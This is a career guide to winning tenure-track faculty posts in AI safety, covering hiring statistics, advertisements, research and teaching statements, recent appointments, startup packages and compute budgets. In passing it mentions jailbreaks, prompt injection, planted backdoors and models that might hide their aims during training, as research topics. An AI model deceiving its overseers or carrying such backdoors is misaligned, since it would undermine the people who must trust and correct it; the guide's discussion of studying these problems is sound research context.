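# Getting a tenure-track faculty post as an AI safety researcher

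## How faculty hiring works and how much demand there is

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It covers alignment (making a system pursue what its developers and users intend), robustness, interpretability, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and the technical side of governance. Researchers work on it at universities, non-profit and government institutes, and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A researcher who wants to lead a group of doctoral students and choose problems freely at a university normally needs a tenure-track post, which in North America is usually an assistant professorship in a computer science department.

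A tenure-track post is a faculty job that leads to a tenure decision after about five to seven years. Tenure is a permanent appointment that the university can end only for narrow reasons. Assistant professors who pass usually become associate professors and later full professors, and those who fail have to leave. CISPA, a German national research centre for cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, describes its track in *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027* and likens it to those of top American universities. The centre evaluates junior faculty in their fifth year on their research, ability to build and lead a group, outside funding and contribution to the scientific community. They also have a mid-term review, which gives them some warning of how they are doing. Those who pass the final evaluation get a permanent contract, and those who fail get one more year. New parents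 can delay the decision by one year.

American contracts often split the same period into shorter terms. The University of Washington Information School's *Assistant Professor, Tenure-Track, AI* offers a renewable three-year term, paid for nine months of each year. Professors commonly draw their summer salary from grants. Full-time tenured and tenure-track jobs fell from 53% of all faculty posts in 1987 to 32% in 2023, according to an American Association of University Professors analysis cited by Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site.

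### Who decides, and when

To hire a professor, a department first asks its dean, who can fund only a limited number of posts, for permission to run a search. A committee of professors then writes the advertisement, reads the applications and letters, and invites a short list of candidates for a day or two of interviews and a research talk. The department's professors vote, and the dean, and at many universities the provost (the chief academic officer), approves the choice. The candidate then negotiates the salary and the startup package, which is the money, student support, equipment and reduced teaching that a university promises a new professor for the first years. A safety researcher therefore needs a dean to agree to the post, and then has to convince professors who mostly work on other subjects.

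That earlier step is usually invisible to candidates. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026), an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, describes one case. Harvard had paused faculty hiring in 2025. In March 2026 its dean of science, David Johnston, told department chairs that the division could bid for roughly five posts if they shared a coherent intellectual thread and had some tie to undergraduate teaching. He chose the use of advanced AI tools in science as the thread based on what he thought the university would fund, partly because its leaders were already promoting AI in research. Candidates had no part in the choice. "I strongly believe that this is our only opportunity" to fill posts in the next year, he wrote. The division won permission for five and a half.

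Hiring runs from autumn to spring, for posts that begin the following summer or autumn. Some departments start early. *CS Faculty Hiring*, from Grinnell College, a liberal-arts college in Iowa, gives 2 October 2026 as its date. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin opened its season in October and interviews early applicants in the autumn, according to its *Faculty Recruiting*. In the 2025–26 season, the department at Johns Hopkins University offered "early action", according to *Tenure-Track Faculty*. From 15 October, it could interview candidates and make offers in the autumn, and candidates could hold those offers until the usual spring deadlines.

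Most application deadlines fall later. Stanford University will start reviewing applications for its *Computer Science Assistant or untenured Associate Professor* post on 1 December 2026, accept them until 4 January 2027 and hold interviews in the winter term. CISPA accepts applications until 3 January and interviews from February. Offers tend to arrive in the spring, so the whole process takes six months or more. A candidate who first looks at advertisements in December has already missed a few deadlines.

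### Searches, hires and refusals

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* has the best data on hiring outcomes. It is the 55th edition of a yearly survey of departments that grant doctorates in computing. The association, a North American body, invited 226 departments, colleges and schools, and 141 responded, 133 in the United States and eight in Canada. The survey covers computing as a whole, with no data on AI safety, and leaves out the many colleges that teach computer science without a doctoral programme.

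In 2025, 101 of these units tried to fill 388 assistant professorships and filled 303, or 78%, according to *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, the hiring chapter of the Computing Research Association's survey. Wills found a similar rate in *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2017*, where 155 institutions had filled 241 of 323 tenure-track posts, or 75%, though that sample was a different mix of institutions.

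Refused offers were the most common reason that posts stayed empty, accounting for 45 of the 98 reasons units gave. Another 21 were failures to find anyone who met the unit's goals, 15 were searches still in progress, and seven were vacancies that the unit was leaving open for administrative reasons. These answers cover every kind of post from professor to postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate), so the shares for assistant professors alone could differ. Still, the pattern fits a market in which many departments pursue the same few people. When its top candidates refuse, a department may prefer to search again the next year rather than make an offer to the candidate in tenth place.

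Few people now go straight from a doctorate to a professorship. Of the 218 new assistant professors whose origin the units reported, 82 (38%) came from postdocs, 74 (34%) from other schools and 17% directly from a PhD. The Computing Research Association says that hires from industry went mostly to posts off the tenure track, but by its own counts about 25 of the 218 assistant professors appear to have come from companies. This suggests that safety researchers at frontier labs can still return to academia on the tenure track.

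To track trends, the association uses a fixed cohort of 89 units that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. In that cohort, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% between 2024 and 2025, to 1,100, which is still a fifth more than in 2020. The number of associate professors fell by 1.1% and of full professors by 5.4%, making 2025 the first year in the series in which all three ranks shrank. Promotions can reduce the number of assistant professors, but a fall in all three ranks means that departures exceeded hiring. Of the 267 departures that units reported for 2025, 105 were retirements, 101 were moves to other universities, and only 20 were moves to non-academic jobs.

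According to the same chapter, the units expect to have 1,645 assistant professors next year, up from 1,475 now, a net gain of 170. The chapter describes the 1,645 as anticipated hiring, so it is easy to misread as the number of new hires.

The Computing Research Association reports a record 1,351 computer science doctorates for 2024–25. The 303 assistant professorships filled amount to about 22 for every 100 new doctorates. But a third of the new assistant professors came from faculty posts at other schools, and each of those moves left a vacancy behind. If the known origins hold for all 303 posts, about 200 went to people who weren't already on the faculty of another school, or 15 per 100 new doctorates. Only about 52 went to people fresh from a PhD, or roughly four per 100.

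None of these figures is a candidate's chance of success. Many graduates never apply, and those who do also compete with people who finished in earlier years or took their degrees abroad. The posts include those in computer engineering and information schools, while the doctorates are in computer science only. The 1,351 is a trend figure, and since the association bases most of its trends on units that answered every year, it probably leaves out some of the departments that reported searches. The true number of competitors would then be higher. Colleges outside the survey also hire, which reduces the competition. Wills (2024), in *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students*, counted more than 800 American institutions that award bachelor's degrees in computer science but not doctorates in it. Even after these corrections, there are several new doctorates for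 each post, and a postdoc is the more usual way in.

### Advertised posts since 2023

Job advertisements show demand earlier than hires do. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has for more than a decade counted the tenure-track searches advertised by about mid-November and sorted them into 16 research areas. A "2024" search is one advertised in autumn 2023. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* reported close to 1,000 posts for 2023 (Wills, 2022) and 865 for 2024 (Wills, 2024). Wills attributed the drop mainly to American doctoral departments, which were seeking 16% fewer people each.

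The 2026 figures are second-hand. Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on a job-listing site, reports 588 posts at 311 institutions, citing an unnamed review whose categories match those of Wills. The article needs careful reading. It says nearly half the posts were in AI-related fields, which is true only if security is counted with AI. It also says the number of doctorates was flat in a period when the Taulbee figures show a record. Its claim that tenure-track "hiring" fell by 33% from 2024 refers to advertised posts, and the totals for the two years give a similar fall of 32%.

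| Searches for | Institutions | Posts | AI, data mining and machine learning | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | close to 1,000 | 18% (about 180 posts) | not given |
| 2024 | 423 | 865 | 21% (about 182) | 18% (about 156) |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% (about 171) | 21% (about 123) |

The post counts in brackets come from simple multiplication. The AI share for 2026 is the highest on record, but the number of AI posts is slightly lower than it was two years before. The share rose because posts outside AI and security fell by 44%, from about 527 to about 294. Some researchers in those other areas will presumably now describe their work as AI.

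Wills published the 2023 count in December 2022 and the 2024 count in January 2024. On that timetable, the 2027 count should appear around the turn of the year. It will be the first to reflect autumn 2026 enrolment figures.

### How much of the demand is for safety

Neither the Taulbee Survey nor the Wills count has a category for safety. A safety post could be counted in the AI cluster or the security cluster, or in neither if the department advertised for all areas at once. The 294 or so posts in the two clusters for 2026 are a loose upper limit on the number that departments might have designed with safety in mind, and the real number is almost certainly a small fraction of that. A handful of advertisements from the 2026–27 season show the range of wording but are too few to estimate proportions.

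The clearest request for safety research comes from the information systems department at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Its advertisement, *Tenure-Track Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI*, lists "AI safety, robustness, security, and resilience" first among its topics, followed by model governance, evaluation and verification, then bias and transparency. Many departments and public funders use "trustworthy AI" for work that overlaps with safety and also covers privacy, fairness and explainability. The department has one post, paying $120,000 to $140,000 a year, and gives full consideration to applications that arrive by 10 December 2026. CISPA also lists the security, privacy and safety of AI models and autonomous agents first, ahead of generative models, interpretability, reinforcement learning and computer vision. The University of Washington Information School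 is hiring in AI "broadly defined" and lists safety near the end of its examples, beside governance, policy and cybersecurity.

Safety is one of several topics in all three listings, so a specialist would compete with people who work on fairness, language processing or vision. None of the three employers is an ordinary computer science department. Three cases are too few to generalize about the market, but they are a reason to search beyond those departments' listings.

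Other departments use related terms. Bowdoin College's *Assistant Professor of Computer Science* especially encourages work that touches on trustworthy AI, such as explainability, interpretability and privacy. An interpretability researcher would fit that description, but one who studies deceptive behaviour in AI agents would have to explain how their work fits. The post also requires teaching two courses per semester, compared with one at CISPA. The University of Georgia's *hiring tenure track assistant professor positions* lists one post in AI security and one in system security, but the notice is undated and may be from an earlier hiring season.

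Safety researchers who work on attacks against models, or on containing agents, can honestly apply for security posts. In a comparison for the 2018 searches, the Computing Research Association reported that security accounted for 20% of the posts departments sought but only 4% of new doctorates. That gap may have narrowed since, but demand has lasted, with security at 21% of posts for 2026. In the 2024 count, Wills found that security was the most sought area at institutions without doctoral programmes.

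Other advertisements seek researchers who use AI as a tool for another science. Gerstein and Mahajan describe five searches at Harvard, and four are explicitly of this kind: two in statistics and AI, one in quantum science and AI, and one in life science and AI (Hellmiss, 2026, *Tenure-Track Professor in Life Science and AI*). The fifth is in landscape ecology and remote sensing. The statistics advertisements use the word "trustworthy", but they apply it to scientific discovery made with AI, not to the safety of AI systems. A separate search in Harvard's engineering school, for someone "bridging AI with other areas of Computer Science", would suit a safety researcher better. Boston University's *Faculty Positions* shows a similar mix, with one assistant professorship in human-centred data science and AI and another in AI for science and engineering.

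The remaining advertisements neither favor safety researchers nor put them at a disadvantage. Baylor University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* advertisement is for two positions in "broad areas" of AI, data science and machine learning. Stanford University invites applications from all areas of computer science and gives more weight to originality and promise than to the candidate's specialty. A safety researcher can apply to either as a machine learning researcher who works on safety, but will compete with applicants from across the field.

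Some departments advertise specifically for AI safety researchers, but such posts seem to be few. There are more opportunities in posts advertised in AI, in security or with no specified area, where a safety researcher has to be the strongest candidate in a broader pool.

### Enrolment, grants and the supply of new posts

Departments justify new posts largely by the number of students they have to teach, so falling computer science enrolment has quickly weakened their case for hiring. According to National Student Clearinghouse Research Center figures in MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), enrolment in four-year US computer science programmes rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell by 11% to 206,442 in 2025. Early figures for autumn 2026 suggest a steeper decline. The article reports a 48% fall at the University of Michigan,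 which had 2,503 declared majors at its peak in autumn 2023.

MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive -2-* (2026) quotes faculty members at several institutions as saying that some departments hired for the peak and now have more instructors than they need. Colleges can let temporary teachers go when their contracts end, but Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College, pointed out that a college which hired ten tenured professors five years ago can do little to move those resources elsewhere. A department in that position may have no new post until somebody retires. Not every department is overstaffed. At Williams College, course enrolments fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026, and the chair welcomed the drop after a decade of turning students away from introductory courses. Michael Clarkson, a professor at Cornell, argued that universities should not react instantly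 to shifts in what students choose.

The loss of master's students may hurt sooner, because their fees are income for the department. The Computing Research Association found that total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26% in 2025, to 26,367. It names visa and immigration problems among the likely causes and expects immediate effects on revenue where international students make up over half of new admissions. Yet the same departments said they were planning to add 170 assistant professors. They said this between October 2025 and February 2026, before the autumn 2026 enrolments were known, and their plans still need a dean's approval, so the fall in advertised posts is firmer evidence of demand.

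Federal research funding also affects hiring. A university spends heavily to set up a new professor and hopes the professor will win grants, which also bring in overhead, an amount added to a grant's direct costs to pay for buildings and administration. When grants are unpredictable, that spending looks riskier, and a dean can delay hiring for a year without visible harm. Many universities are already short of money. By August 2026, Higher Ed Dive was reporting continued layoffs of staff and faculty at institutions that expected deficits in the 2027 fiscal year.

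The Harvard case suggests that AI posts have some protection from all this, because a dean who can win only five posts can win them with AI as the theme. That protection depends on AI being in fashion among university leaders, and some professors distrust the fashion. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb told Gerstein and Mahajan that it would be prudent to wait a few years before committing to a large round of appointments around a technology that changes so fast.

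Competition for faculty posts will eventually ease as fewer new PhDs enter the market. New doctoral enrolments in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, which the Computing Research Association expects to reduce the number of graduates in the early 2030s. People applying in the next few hiring seasons will still compete with record cohorts of graduates.

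## Choosing departments and making the application

### Where to apply

A candidate can aim for the few universities where AI safety research is already strong, such as MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student researching AI safety at MIT, thought this an excellent plan for exceptional candidates. He suggested that everyone else look for rich universities that are strong in mathematics and highly regarded overall, but weaker in computer science and willing to spend money to improve it. To find them, he compared the world's top 60 universities overall with the top 60 in computer science and in mathematics, though he warned that rankings are crude. A new professor at one of these universities could arrive during a wave of hiring and gain influence as the department grew. They would also have little competition for students who wanted to work on safety.

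The plan assumes more choice than most candidates have. Berkeley has taken in roughly 50 doctoral students in AI in a single year, while even a top-25 department hires only a few professors a year across all of computer science. Few candidates get offers from several strong universities, and fewer still get offers so close in quality that a consideration like Casper's would decide between them.

A weaker department also attracts weaker doctoral applicants, and a professor's output depends heavily on doctoral students. Undergraduates can make up for some of this, because they usually choose a university for its overall reputation, and at some universities they are better researchers than the doctoral students. The problem may also be smaller for safety researchers than for other new professors, because students who want to work on safety have few supervisors to choose from. A good safety group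 can therefore attract students who would never otherwise have considered the department, but only if they have heard of the group, which favours candidates already known in the field.

Johns Hopkins University's Whiting School of Engineering is an example of a hiring wave. In an undated advertisement, it reported 22 tenure-track hires in AI in the previous year, as part of an expansion by 150 professors. The clusters it was hiring for included the governance and ethics of AI, and the security and safety of autonomous systems. A department replacing one retired professor can't hire across so many areas. But budgets have tightened since Casper made his proposal, so a candidate should ask whether a planned expansion is still funded.

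The proposal is probably most useful for lengthening the list of applications. *Note from my 2024-2025 academic job search* (Asai, 2025) describes applying to about 20 universities, sometimes to more than one department at each, before accepting a post at Carnegie Mellon University. Asai works on language models, not safety, but faced many of the same committees. Herbert's *Faculty Application Advice* also recommends trying several departments at one university, and adds that a committee may interview someone whose work it likes even if they don't quite fit the advertisement. Candidates still need to decide how low-ranked a university they would accept. One safety researcher who chose academia was prepared to move anywhere in the world, but would have reconsidered if no university in the top 100 had made an offer.

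Some safety researchers will fit better outside computer science. Jacob Steinhardt and Victor Veitch, who both work on safety, took posts in statistics departments. *The Job Market Campaign* (2025) is a first-hand account of a search, mainly in statistics, that ended with several offers and a post at the University of British Columbia. A statistics committee will presumably look for a contribution to statistical inference, so research on how much a safety test reveals about a model's later behaviour would suit it better than a new method for attacking models.

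Information schools combine computing with social science and suit research on how people use AI systems. Policy schools want evidence of practical influence. Harvard Kennedy School's *faculty appointments* lists "achievement in applied public policy and management" as one of five criteria, alongside teaching, research, potential contribution to the institution and "quality of mind". These schools don't have openings for junior technology faculty every year, and the Kennedy School's dedicated technology search for 2027 is for a senior, tenured professor. Law schools generally expect a law degree and publications in law journals, which limits their posts to the few people trained in both law and AI.

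Asai also applied to electrical engineering and information science departments, but most of the interview invitations came from computer science departments. A professor outside computer science may have trouble supervising computer science doctoral students, so a candidate should ask about a joint or affiliated appointment before accepting an offer.

### Presenting safety work to a committee

Most members of a hiring committee will work on something other than safety, so they need to judge the candidate's work by standards they know. It helps to claim an established subfield, such as machine learning, language processing, security or human-computer interaction, and then explain safety as the problem that connects the papers. The candidate's publication venues and letter writers usually determine which subfield the candidate can credibly claim. Candidates can also adapt the label to the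 advertisement. Stony Brook University advertised computer science posts for autumn 2026 in "Trustworthy AI in the era of Large Language models", a phrase a safety researcher could use because it accurately describes much of the field's work.

The research statement has to show what the candidate has done and what their group would do next. Asai heard that the most important pages are the first, which summarizes the research, and the last, which covers future work, and built the statement around three core papers. Jiang's published statement from the 2025–26 season, *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*, follows a similar plan for safety work. Its first page sets out three themes: modelling human morality and values, building safeguards for language models, and having humans and AI systems improve one another.

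For each theme, Jiang gives evidence that a professor of databases or graphics could weigh without knowing about attacks on language models. Some of it shows that other people rely on the research. WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful requests and responses, has been downloaded more than 230,000 times, and developers of openly released models such as OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 used the group's safety work. The statement also lists prizes and reports measured results, for example that Delphi, a model of moral judgment, reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

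On the last page, Jiang proposes safety methods for groups of interacting agents, AI that helps with scientific discovery, and a platform for studying how people and AI systems adapt to each other. Jiang ties each proposal to earlier papers, which makes it easier to believe the group could carry it out. Jiang leaves out costs and likely sponsors, which is normal in a research statement, but a candidate should have both ready for the interview.

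It is harder to present topics that few computer scientists have studied, such as whether a model could hide its aims during training. Some safety researchers with academic experience say that people are too quick to call such topics unpublishable, and that almost any topic can be published if the author explains it more carefully and supports the claims with formal definitions and proofs, or with well-designed experiments. They argue that this also makes the research better, because other machine learning researchers can build on it and the author can tell whether the work is making progress. People can argue for years about whether a system is "optimizing" for something if nobody defines the word or describes an experiment that would settle the question.

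Other researchers reply that computer science undervalues conceptual work. Much speculative writing turns out to be mistaken, but it also produces many of the ideas that people later test. Researchers in fields that insist on rigour can cite the progress they have made, but they cannot see the progress they lost by discouraging early ideas. A related complaint is that machine learning reviewers prefer new algorithms to careful evaluations and studies of how existing systems fail. One compromise is to accept new ideas in rough form, and to demand formal work once a topic has a large literature in which people talk past each other.

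A candidate has to persuade the committee as it is, though the critics may well be right about what is good for the field. Conceptual essays are unlikely to win a post in computer science without technical papers. A candidate who cares about a speculative question can include it in the future plans, with the first experiment that would help answer it.

### When to name catastrophic risk

In *Is interest in alignment worth mentioning for grad school applications?*, an older forum discussion about doctoral applications, one contributor thought that talk of existential risk or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would put off most potential supervisors, and that mainstream safety terms would be a better choice. This was one person's impression about students, who depend on a single supervisor's goodwill.

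The subject is easier to raise now that AI companies raise it themselves. In April 2026, Casper gave a talk titled *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep* to the computer science department at the University of Maryland (Casper, 2026). The abstract begins with developers' warnings in 2025 that their systems were starting to cross risk thresholds for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It then explains that attackers can use prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads) against closed models and can retrain openly released ones on harmful data. A listener can see why better safeguards would be useful without having an opinion on whether AI will cause human extinction.

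That is a good pattern for a job talk. If the research is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the candidate should say so early and briefly, describe a specific way the harm could happen, and give some evidence for it. Estimates of the probability of extinction can wait until somebody asks. Casper puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5% to 10%, and told the podcast host Liron Shapira that this makes him sound like a "total doomer" in some rooms and one of the least worried people in others.

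Hiding one's views would be a mistake, though. Committee members can look candidates up, and a professor who has concealed the reason for their research will find it awkward to recruit students for it. Casper's website linked to his core beliefs about AI risks while he was looking for a post.

### Letters, teaching and the job talk

American departments typically ask for three to six letters of recommendation, according to Asai, who had confirmed five writers by early September. By early November the writers had the statements and a short summary of Asai's research, teaching and service. Asai also stresses letters from outside the candidate's university, even from people who have never worked with the candidate. For a safety researcher, at least one letter should come from someone respected in the wider field for work outside safety, because praise from safety specialists alone leaves the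 committee unsure how the research compares with the rest of machine learning. Letter writers also have to explain what the candidate did on papers with many authors.

The teaching statement should show that the candidate can teach courses the department already needs to staff, such as introductory machine learning. A seminar on AI safety is an attractive extra. Specific teaching experience is more persuasive than a general account of a teaching philosophy. Jiang, for example, had been head teaching assistant for a language-processing class of more than 230 students and had helped design the course. Asai heard of one department that generally preferred candidates with strong research and some record in teaching or service to those with strong research alone.

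Many departments hold a video interview of 15 to 60 minutes, often with a short talk, before inviting candidates to visit. Interviewers repeatedly asked Asai why someone in a field so popular with companies would want to be a professor. Safety candidates should expect the same question, and "academic freedom" is a weak answer unless they can name a project that a frontier lab would be unlikely to support or publish.

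The job talk during the visit has to convince experts in other areas that the work matters. Professors use it as the starting point for their individual meetings, but some will miss it, so Asai recommends having a five-minute version as well. *What I Wish I Knew Before the Academic Job Market* warns that a poor talk can rule out a candidate who is strong in every other way, and that the questions afterwards often matter as much as the talk. The questions give the department a first look at how the candidate would behave as a colleague.

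The first full version of Asai's talk, in December, needed major restructuring, and the practice talks in January went badly because Asai had started preparing late. Some of the best feedback came from two practice sessions with people outside language processing. A safety researcher could practice the talk in front of people who work on operating systems or theory, then ask them to explain the main result.

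### Five recent appointments

Successful candidates show which combinations of department and research have worked, but not how often, because people with similar records who got no offer rarely announce it. Jiang, whose statement is a strong example, joined the chip company NVIDIA as a research scientist in April 2026. This doesn't show that the search failed, because candidates turn down offers and some new professors spend a year at a company first.

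**Stephen Casper, Harvard Kennedy School.** In late 2025, Casper announced on his website that he was looking for professorships in computer science and in policy. The Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy, and he is also affiliated with Harvard's engineering school. He came directly from a computer science PhD at MIT, during which he did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Shapira, the post is new and on the tenure track, and Casper had 61 papers on Google Scholar with about 5,000 citations.

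Harvard Kennedy School's *Technology and Public Policy Search (open rank)* suggests why the school hired Casper. It advertised two posts, one of them in science, technology and global affairs and affiliated with the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. The possible fields for that post included AI and autonomous systems, cybersecurity and biosecurity. In September 2026 the Belfer Center (2026) introduced Casper as new faculty working on AI safeguards, incidents and governance. He may well have filled that post, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

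The school also wanted someone with a demonstrated interest in policy. Casper writes for the International AI Safety Report and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, a document on priorities for safety research. He told Shapira that he spends about half his time on governance and the other half mainly on safeguards that survive attempts to retrain an open model. Few doctoral students in machine learning have a comparable policy record, and an applicant can't build one in the months before a deadline. The appointment also doesn't test Casper's earlier proposal, because although Harvard is rich, he was hired by its policy school rather than by a computer science department trying to catch up.

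**Zhijing Jin**, at the University of Toronto, is the clearest example of the conventional route. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Zhijing Jin will become Assistant Professor at the University of Toronto* (2024) announced her computer science appointment in July 2024, while she was still a doctoral student, with a start in 2025. She was a postdoc for part of the time in between, so a reader of her CV could wrongly assume that the postdoc led to the job.

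Descriptions of Zhijing Jin's research vary with the audience. Her page at CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds her chair, lists her areas as language models, language processing and causal inference. Her University of Toronto page describes her research as causal reasoning with language models and AI safety in systems of several models. Her page at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, places her in its programme on the science of trustworthy AI. Toronto has not published its reasons for hiring her, but a committee could have justified the hire on language processing and causality alone, with safety as an additional attraction.

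**Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi, Tübingen.** The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute for machine learning, hired two safety researchers to start in autumn 2025. Andriushchenko finished his PhD in 2024 at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and stayed there as a postdoc. He had also worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. His group is called "AI Safety and Alignment". Abdelnabi earned her PhD at CISPA and then worked on AI security at Microsoft. One of her papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that a model later reads. Her group works on safe and cooperative agents, with an emphasis on security.

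These posts differ from ordinary assistant professorships. Both researchers lead independent groups and are also affiliated with the Max Planck Institute. A later call from ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, offered an initial six years with no teaching, generous research funding and the option of a tenure track at Max Planck, though the two researchers' own contracts may differ. Applicants had to send a research statement of at most three pages, a CV and letters. An employer like this has no undergraduate courses to cover, so it can choose almost entirely on research. That probably makes it easier to hire someone who works only on safety.

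**Yaman Yu, University of Washington.** Yu joined the Information School as a tenure-track assistant professor in September 2026. She came from a PhD in information sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (Loerch, 2026, *New professor seeks to make AI safer for youth*). *Information School welcomes new faculty cohort* (University of Washington Information School, 2026) describes her work as a bridge between human-computer interaction, security and privacy, and AI. She studies what happens when children and teenagers turn to AI for support and company, and designs safeguards for them. Her case shows how broadly some departments understand "AI safety", and the same committee might not be as interested in a researcher who studies loss of control over AI systems.

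Only one of the five is in an ordinary computer science department, although such departments do employ people described as safety researchers. George Washington University's *AI in Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists Shi Feng, an assistant professor of computer science, as a researcher in AI safety and alignment. For each of the five, the host could also cite a reason for the hire besides safety, or was unusually free to hire for research alone.

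### Common failures

The simplest way to fail is to apply to too few places and hear nothing in January and February, when other candidates are getting interviews. If each application had an independent one in ten chance of leading to an interview, five applications would give a 41% chance of at least one interview, and 20 would give 88%. The real chances are not independent, because a weak application is weak everywhere and universities often cut hiring at the same time. Around mid-February 2025, some universities Asai was dealing with slowed or froze hiring because of uncertainty over federal grants. Applying in more than one country gives some protection against such cuts. Missed deadlines further reduce the number of places that will consider a candidate, and *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search* lists Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Caltech among the universities that enforced their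 deadlines in one recent season.

If a candidate gets several visits but no offers, the talk is the first thing to suspect. When only safety specialists can follow it, the audience often asks polite questions about definitions, or none at all, instead of the questions about evidence and next steps that a clear talk draws. Practice audiences can reveal this in December, while there is still time to rebuild the talk. After the first visits, interviews may be only a week or two apart.

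A third group of candidates have good papers but no research plan that could win funding. Their statements end with a list of important questions, and in interviews they have trouble saying what their first two students would work on, how much computing the work would take or which funder might support it. Professors notice because they are counting on the new hire's group to win grants. Andriushchenko's plan, by contrast, won funding quickly. About four months after he started, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) announced a $1 million grant for his safety research from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

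## Paying for a research group and its compute

A new professor starts with a startup package from the university and has a few years to replace it with grants. Most of the money pays for people, and in AI safety much of the rest pays for compute, meaning time on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. Several of the main funders of safety research have no open call for proposals at the end of 2026, so the terms of the startup package matter more than they did in 2025.

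### Negotiating the startup package

A computer science startup package usually includes some summer salary, along with cash, student support and a year or two of lighter teaching. The Computing Research Association put the median salary of assistant professors in 2025 at $147,000 in private computer science departments and $129,000 in public ones. If those sums cover nine months, two months of summer pay would add about $33,000 in a private department and $29,000 in a public one.

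Universities rarely publish individual startup packages, so the best guide to what a department might offer is what it gave its recent hires. Candidates have the most bargaining power after receiving an offer and before signing it, because a refusal could leave the post empty for another year. The department chair often has to ask the dean for anything extra, so it helps to give the chair a reason to pass on, such as an experiment that needs a second student from the start. Salary can be hard to raise, especially at public universities with fixed pay scales, but another year of student support or a later deadline for spending the startup money may be easier to get.

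A chair's spoken promise may not outlast the chair's term, so the offer letter should state:

- how much cash there is, when it expires, and whether a parental delay to the tenure decision also extends it
- how many years of student support the university will pay for, and whether that includes tuition and health insurance
- which semesters have reduced teaching, and which summers the university pays for
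- how many GPUs the group can use, of what type, with what priority, and who pays for power and repairs
- whether the cash can pay for cloud computing and access to companies' models
- whether the university will cut the package if the professor wins outside money.

The last point matters particularly in AI safety, where a funder may contribute to the package. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered startup money to new professors, and even to people still on the job market, in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research. A dean who hears about such a grant might offer a smaller package.

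Candidates should also ask who will help them write proposals. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), by the American computing professors Allen and Taufer, points out that richer institutions can provide proposal staff and time away from teaching, which makes it easier to win the next grant. Without that support, the professor does the administrative work too.

For 2026–27, CISPA offers each new professor three fully funded, full-time research staff for the whole five-year track, or 15 person-years of work. It also offers a "generous" research budget, and candidates should ask how large it is. Pay starts at about €6,800 a month before tax, or roughly €82,000 a year, well below the American medians. An American professor with a large cash fund has more freedom to hire a postdoc one year and buy GPUs the next, but the cash buys less as stipends and tuition rise. CISPA's professors still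 need grants for their tenure evaluation, but a rejected proposal is much less likely to leave a student without a salary.

### How much compute safety research needs

The cheapest experiments send requests to a company's model through its API, an interface for outside programs. This is enough to search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), test whether a model keeps to its rules, or build many evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The group pays for each request and needs almost no hardware, but the company can change or withdraw the model partway through a study.

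Research on a model's internals needs open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and modify them. With the weights, researchers can look for internal signs of deception or try to remove dangerous knowledge. They can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and check whether safety training removes it. A few GPUs are enough for smaller models, because the work is mostly running a finished model or fine-tuning it (training it a little further).

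Most of the 21 research areas that Open Philanthropy listed in 2025 could be studied in one of these two ways. A clear exception was designing more transparent architectures. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants in that area to build a model at least on the level of Pythia, a family of fairly small language models made for research. That means training a model from scratch, which costs far more.

Some research requires access that a grant can't buy. A professor who wants to study how misaligned behaviour develops during a frontier lab's training needs the lab's unreleased models and records, so the lab has to cooperate. Researchers can imitate that training with open models, but the results may not apply to the lab's models.

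Academic AI researchers have had little computing hardware. According to Allen and Taufer, a typical respondent to a 2024 survey of these researchers could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Those figures are now two years old. Researchers have since published larger studies of compute and publication, but these leave out people who wanted to publish papers and didn't.

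*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Reported GPU capacity rose, mainly through newer chips and medium-sized groups of GPUs, and a small minority of papers accounted for much of it. Papers with more GPUs tended to get more citations, but GPU resources explained little of the difference in papers' influence. Many authors reported no hardware, which could bias the result. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found a somewhat stronger advantage for groups with fast hardware, especially in industry, but it also found highly cited papers from groups with much less compute.

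Most safety researchers would do better to negotiate for dependable access to a modest number of recent GPUs than for a share of a large but crowded cluster. The median project in the 2025 study lasted 123 days, so waiting a month for GPUs would use up about a quarter of a typical project.

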